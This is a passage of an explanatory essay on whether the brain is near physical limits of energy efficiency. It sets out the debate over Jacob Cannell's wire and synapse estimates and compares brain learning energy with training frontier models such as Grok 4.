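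The most convincing reply came from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces his argument. He imagines a wire 0.1 millimetres long and raises the voltage at one end over 0.1 nanoseconds. A signal crosses the wire in far less time than that, so the voltage rises along the whole length together. Neighbouring sections never hold different bits, so no section has to erase an old bit to copy a new one. The Landauer limit therefore sets no minimum energy for each nanometre of wire.

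Another critic, spxtr, checked Cannell's lower figure of 10 fJ per bit per millimetre against a 100-metre coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in, the cable turns about 0.9 watts into heat. If thermal noise is the only disturbance, it could in theory carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is then about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times lower than Cannell's supposed minimum.

That result assumes a perfect receiver, but ordinary equipment also beats the figure. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* noted that Ethernet can send 10 billion bits a second each way over 100 metres of copper, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That comes to 2 to 5 fJ per bit per millimetre, including the electronics. The limit therefore isn't a law of physics, although these cables are far thicker than an axon or a wire on a chip, so they don't show that a brain could be wired as efficiently.

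Cannell replied that his model correctly predicts the capacitance of real wires, and that this was very unlikely to be a coincidence. The match holds at 1 volt, but at 0.1 volts, charging and discharging a wire of that capacitance takes a hundredth as much energy, about 1.3 fJ per millimetre, compared with Cannell's figure of 10 fJ. Adiabatic switching could reduce the loss further.

The argument about synapses is more evenly balanced. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* asked how the brain could be near any efficiency limit when each spike releases about 10,000 molecules at a synapse, which the cell then has to collect again. Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than pass on a single bit. It stores a strength, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts it during learning. When a signal is carried by particles, random variation in their number limits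 its precision. This variation is about the square root of the number of particles, so telling 256 levels apart (8 bits) takes at least 65,000 of them. Cannell estimates about 100,000, which he says is close to the number of ions that cross the membrane.

This helps explain the brain's apparent wastefulness, but it depends on the choice of 8 bits. At 5 bits, close to what researchers have measured in some synapses, about 1,000 particles would be enough. Cannell defends the choice by arguing that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well.

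A machine doesn't have to represent numbers with crowds of particles either. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous critic DaemonicSigil, puts the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication at under 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. That minimum counts only the energy to erase the 16 input bits, so it applies to a multiplier that erases nothing in its intermediate steps. DaemonicSigil also points out that moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

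Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional machines, which erase bits as they go, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". That qualification removes much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky, because the two are measuring the brain against different limits. Yudkowsky is right about the thermodynamic limit. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who set up the prize and had given a talk supporting Cannell's views, became much more sceptical and called the tile model probably invalid. He described himself as a layman, but Byrnes's argument supports his conclusion.

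It is less certain whether a conventional machine could be much more efficient than the brain. Frank and Edwards' practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic is 29 fJ per operation, or 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP/J. This is slightly below the central estimate for the brain, which supports Cannell's narrower claim. Ho and colleagues' limit, converted to 8 bits, is about 24 times the brain estimate and would allow a much more efficient machine.

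A household wouldn't need that improvement if its model could learn the way a brain does. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes argues that energy efficiency matters little for AI in general. If a machine matched a person's abilities but drew 1,000 times as much power as a brain, he notes, its electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. Such a machine would draw about 20 kW and could run in a house. At human speed, though, it would take 30 years to learn what a 30-year-old knows.

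### What evolution had already done

Evolution has shaped the layout, senses and drives of a newborn's brain and the rules by which its synapses change, so the brain doesn't start as a blank network with random connections. If evolution counts as an earlier stage of training, the 5.3 MWh covers only the last stage.

The earlier part would have used an enormous amount of energy. If 100,000 human ancestors were alive at any time over the past million years, their brains, at 20 watts each, used about 6 × 10^19 joules, more than 50,000 times the energy of Grok 4's run. The full history goes back hundreds of millions of years and includes many other animals. But most of this energy kept animals alive, and only a small part could be said to have tested new designs.

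Evolution also passed on very little information compared with pretraining. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, so it holds no more than about 750 megabytes. The brain's synapses can hold roughly 80,000 times as much, even at the low estimate of their number, so the genome can't specify the strength of each synapse. It works more like a training recipe than a set of finished parameters, and a person has to learn most of the detail.

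The brain's lifetime energy is the fair comparison, because the household run also starts from a known recipe. But nobody has a recipe for a brain like the ones developers can download for training language models, and even a complete account of the brain's energy use wouldn't provide one.

That gap also makes the brain a poor basis for predicting when advanced AI will arrive. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report, which drew partly on Carlsmith's work on the brain, gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052. Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI sooner.

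### One slow learner and many copies

Fifty kilowatts could power 2,500 brains, but running them side by side wouldn't shorten the thirty years each one takes to learn. To fit that learning into 4.4 days, a machine would have to run 2,500 times as fast as a brain. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres a second. Electronic circuits are about a million times faster in both respects. Cannell argues that the brain runs slowly because this saves energy, and that a brain-like machine running 1,000 times faster would need about 1,000 times the power. If so, running 2,500 times as fast would take about 50 kilowatts.

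The machine would also need to take in experience 2,500 times as fast as a person does. A computer can supply text or simulated surroundings at that rate, but it can't speed up a conversation with a teacher or a laboratory experiment. Learning that depends on other people or the physical world could therefore slow the machine down.

After training, the machine would know about as much as one educated person. Claude can answer questions about law, chemistry, medieval history and dozens of programming languages, a range no individual has. Cannell wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 had far more stored knowledge than any one human but lacked much of an expert's ability to reason about new problems. Later models reason much better, and they still know about more subjects than any one person. A brain-like machine that learned several professions one after another would need several times the energy, though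 perhaps still much less than training a frontier model.

A developer can also copy a trained model. The electricity used to train Grok 4 would power about 59,000 brains for thirty years, but if 59,000 copies of the model are at work, the training energy per copy is about what one brain uses in that time. Each new person has to learn from the beginning, and so might each machine that learns in its own analog parts, like Tkachenko's spring network.
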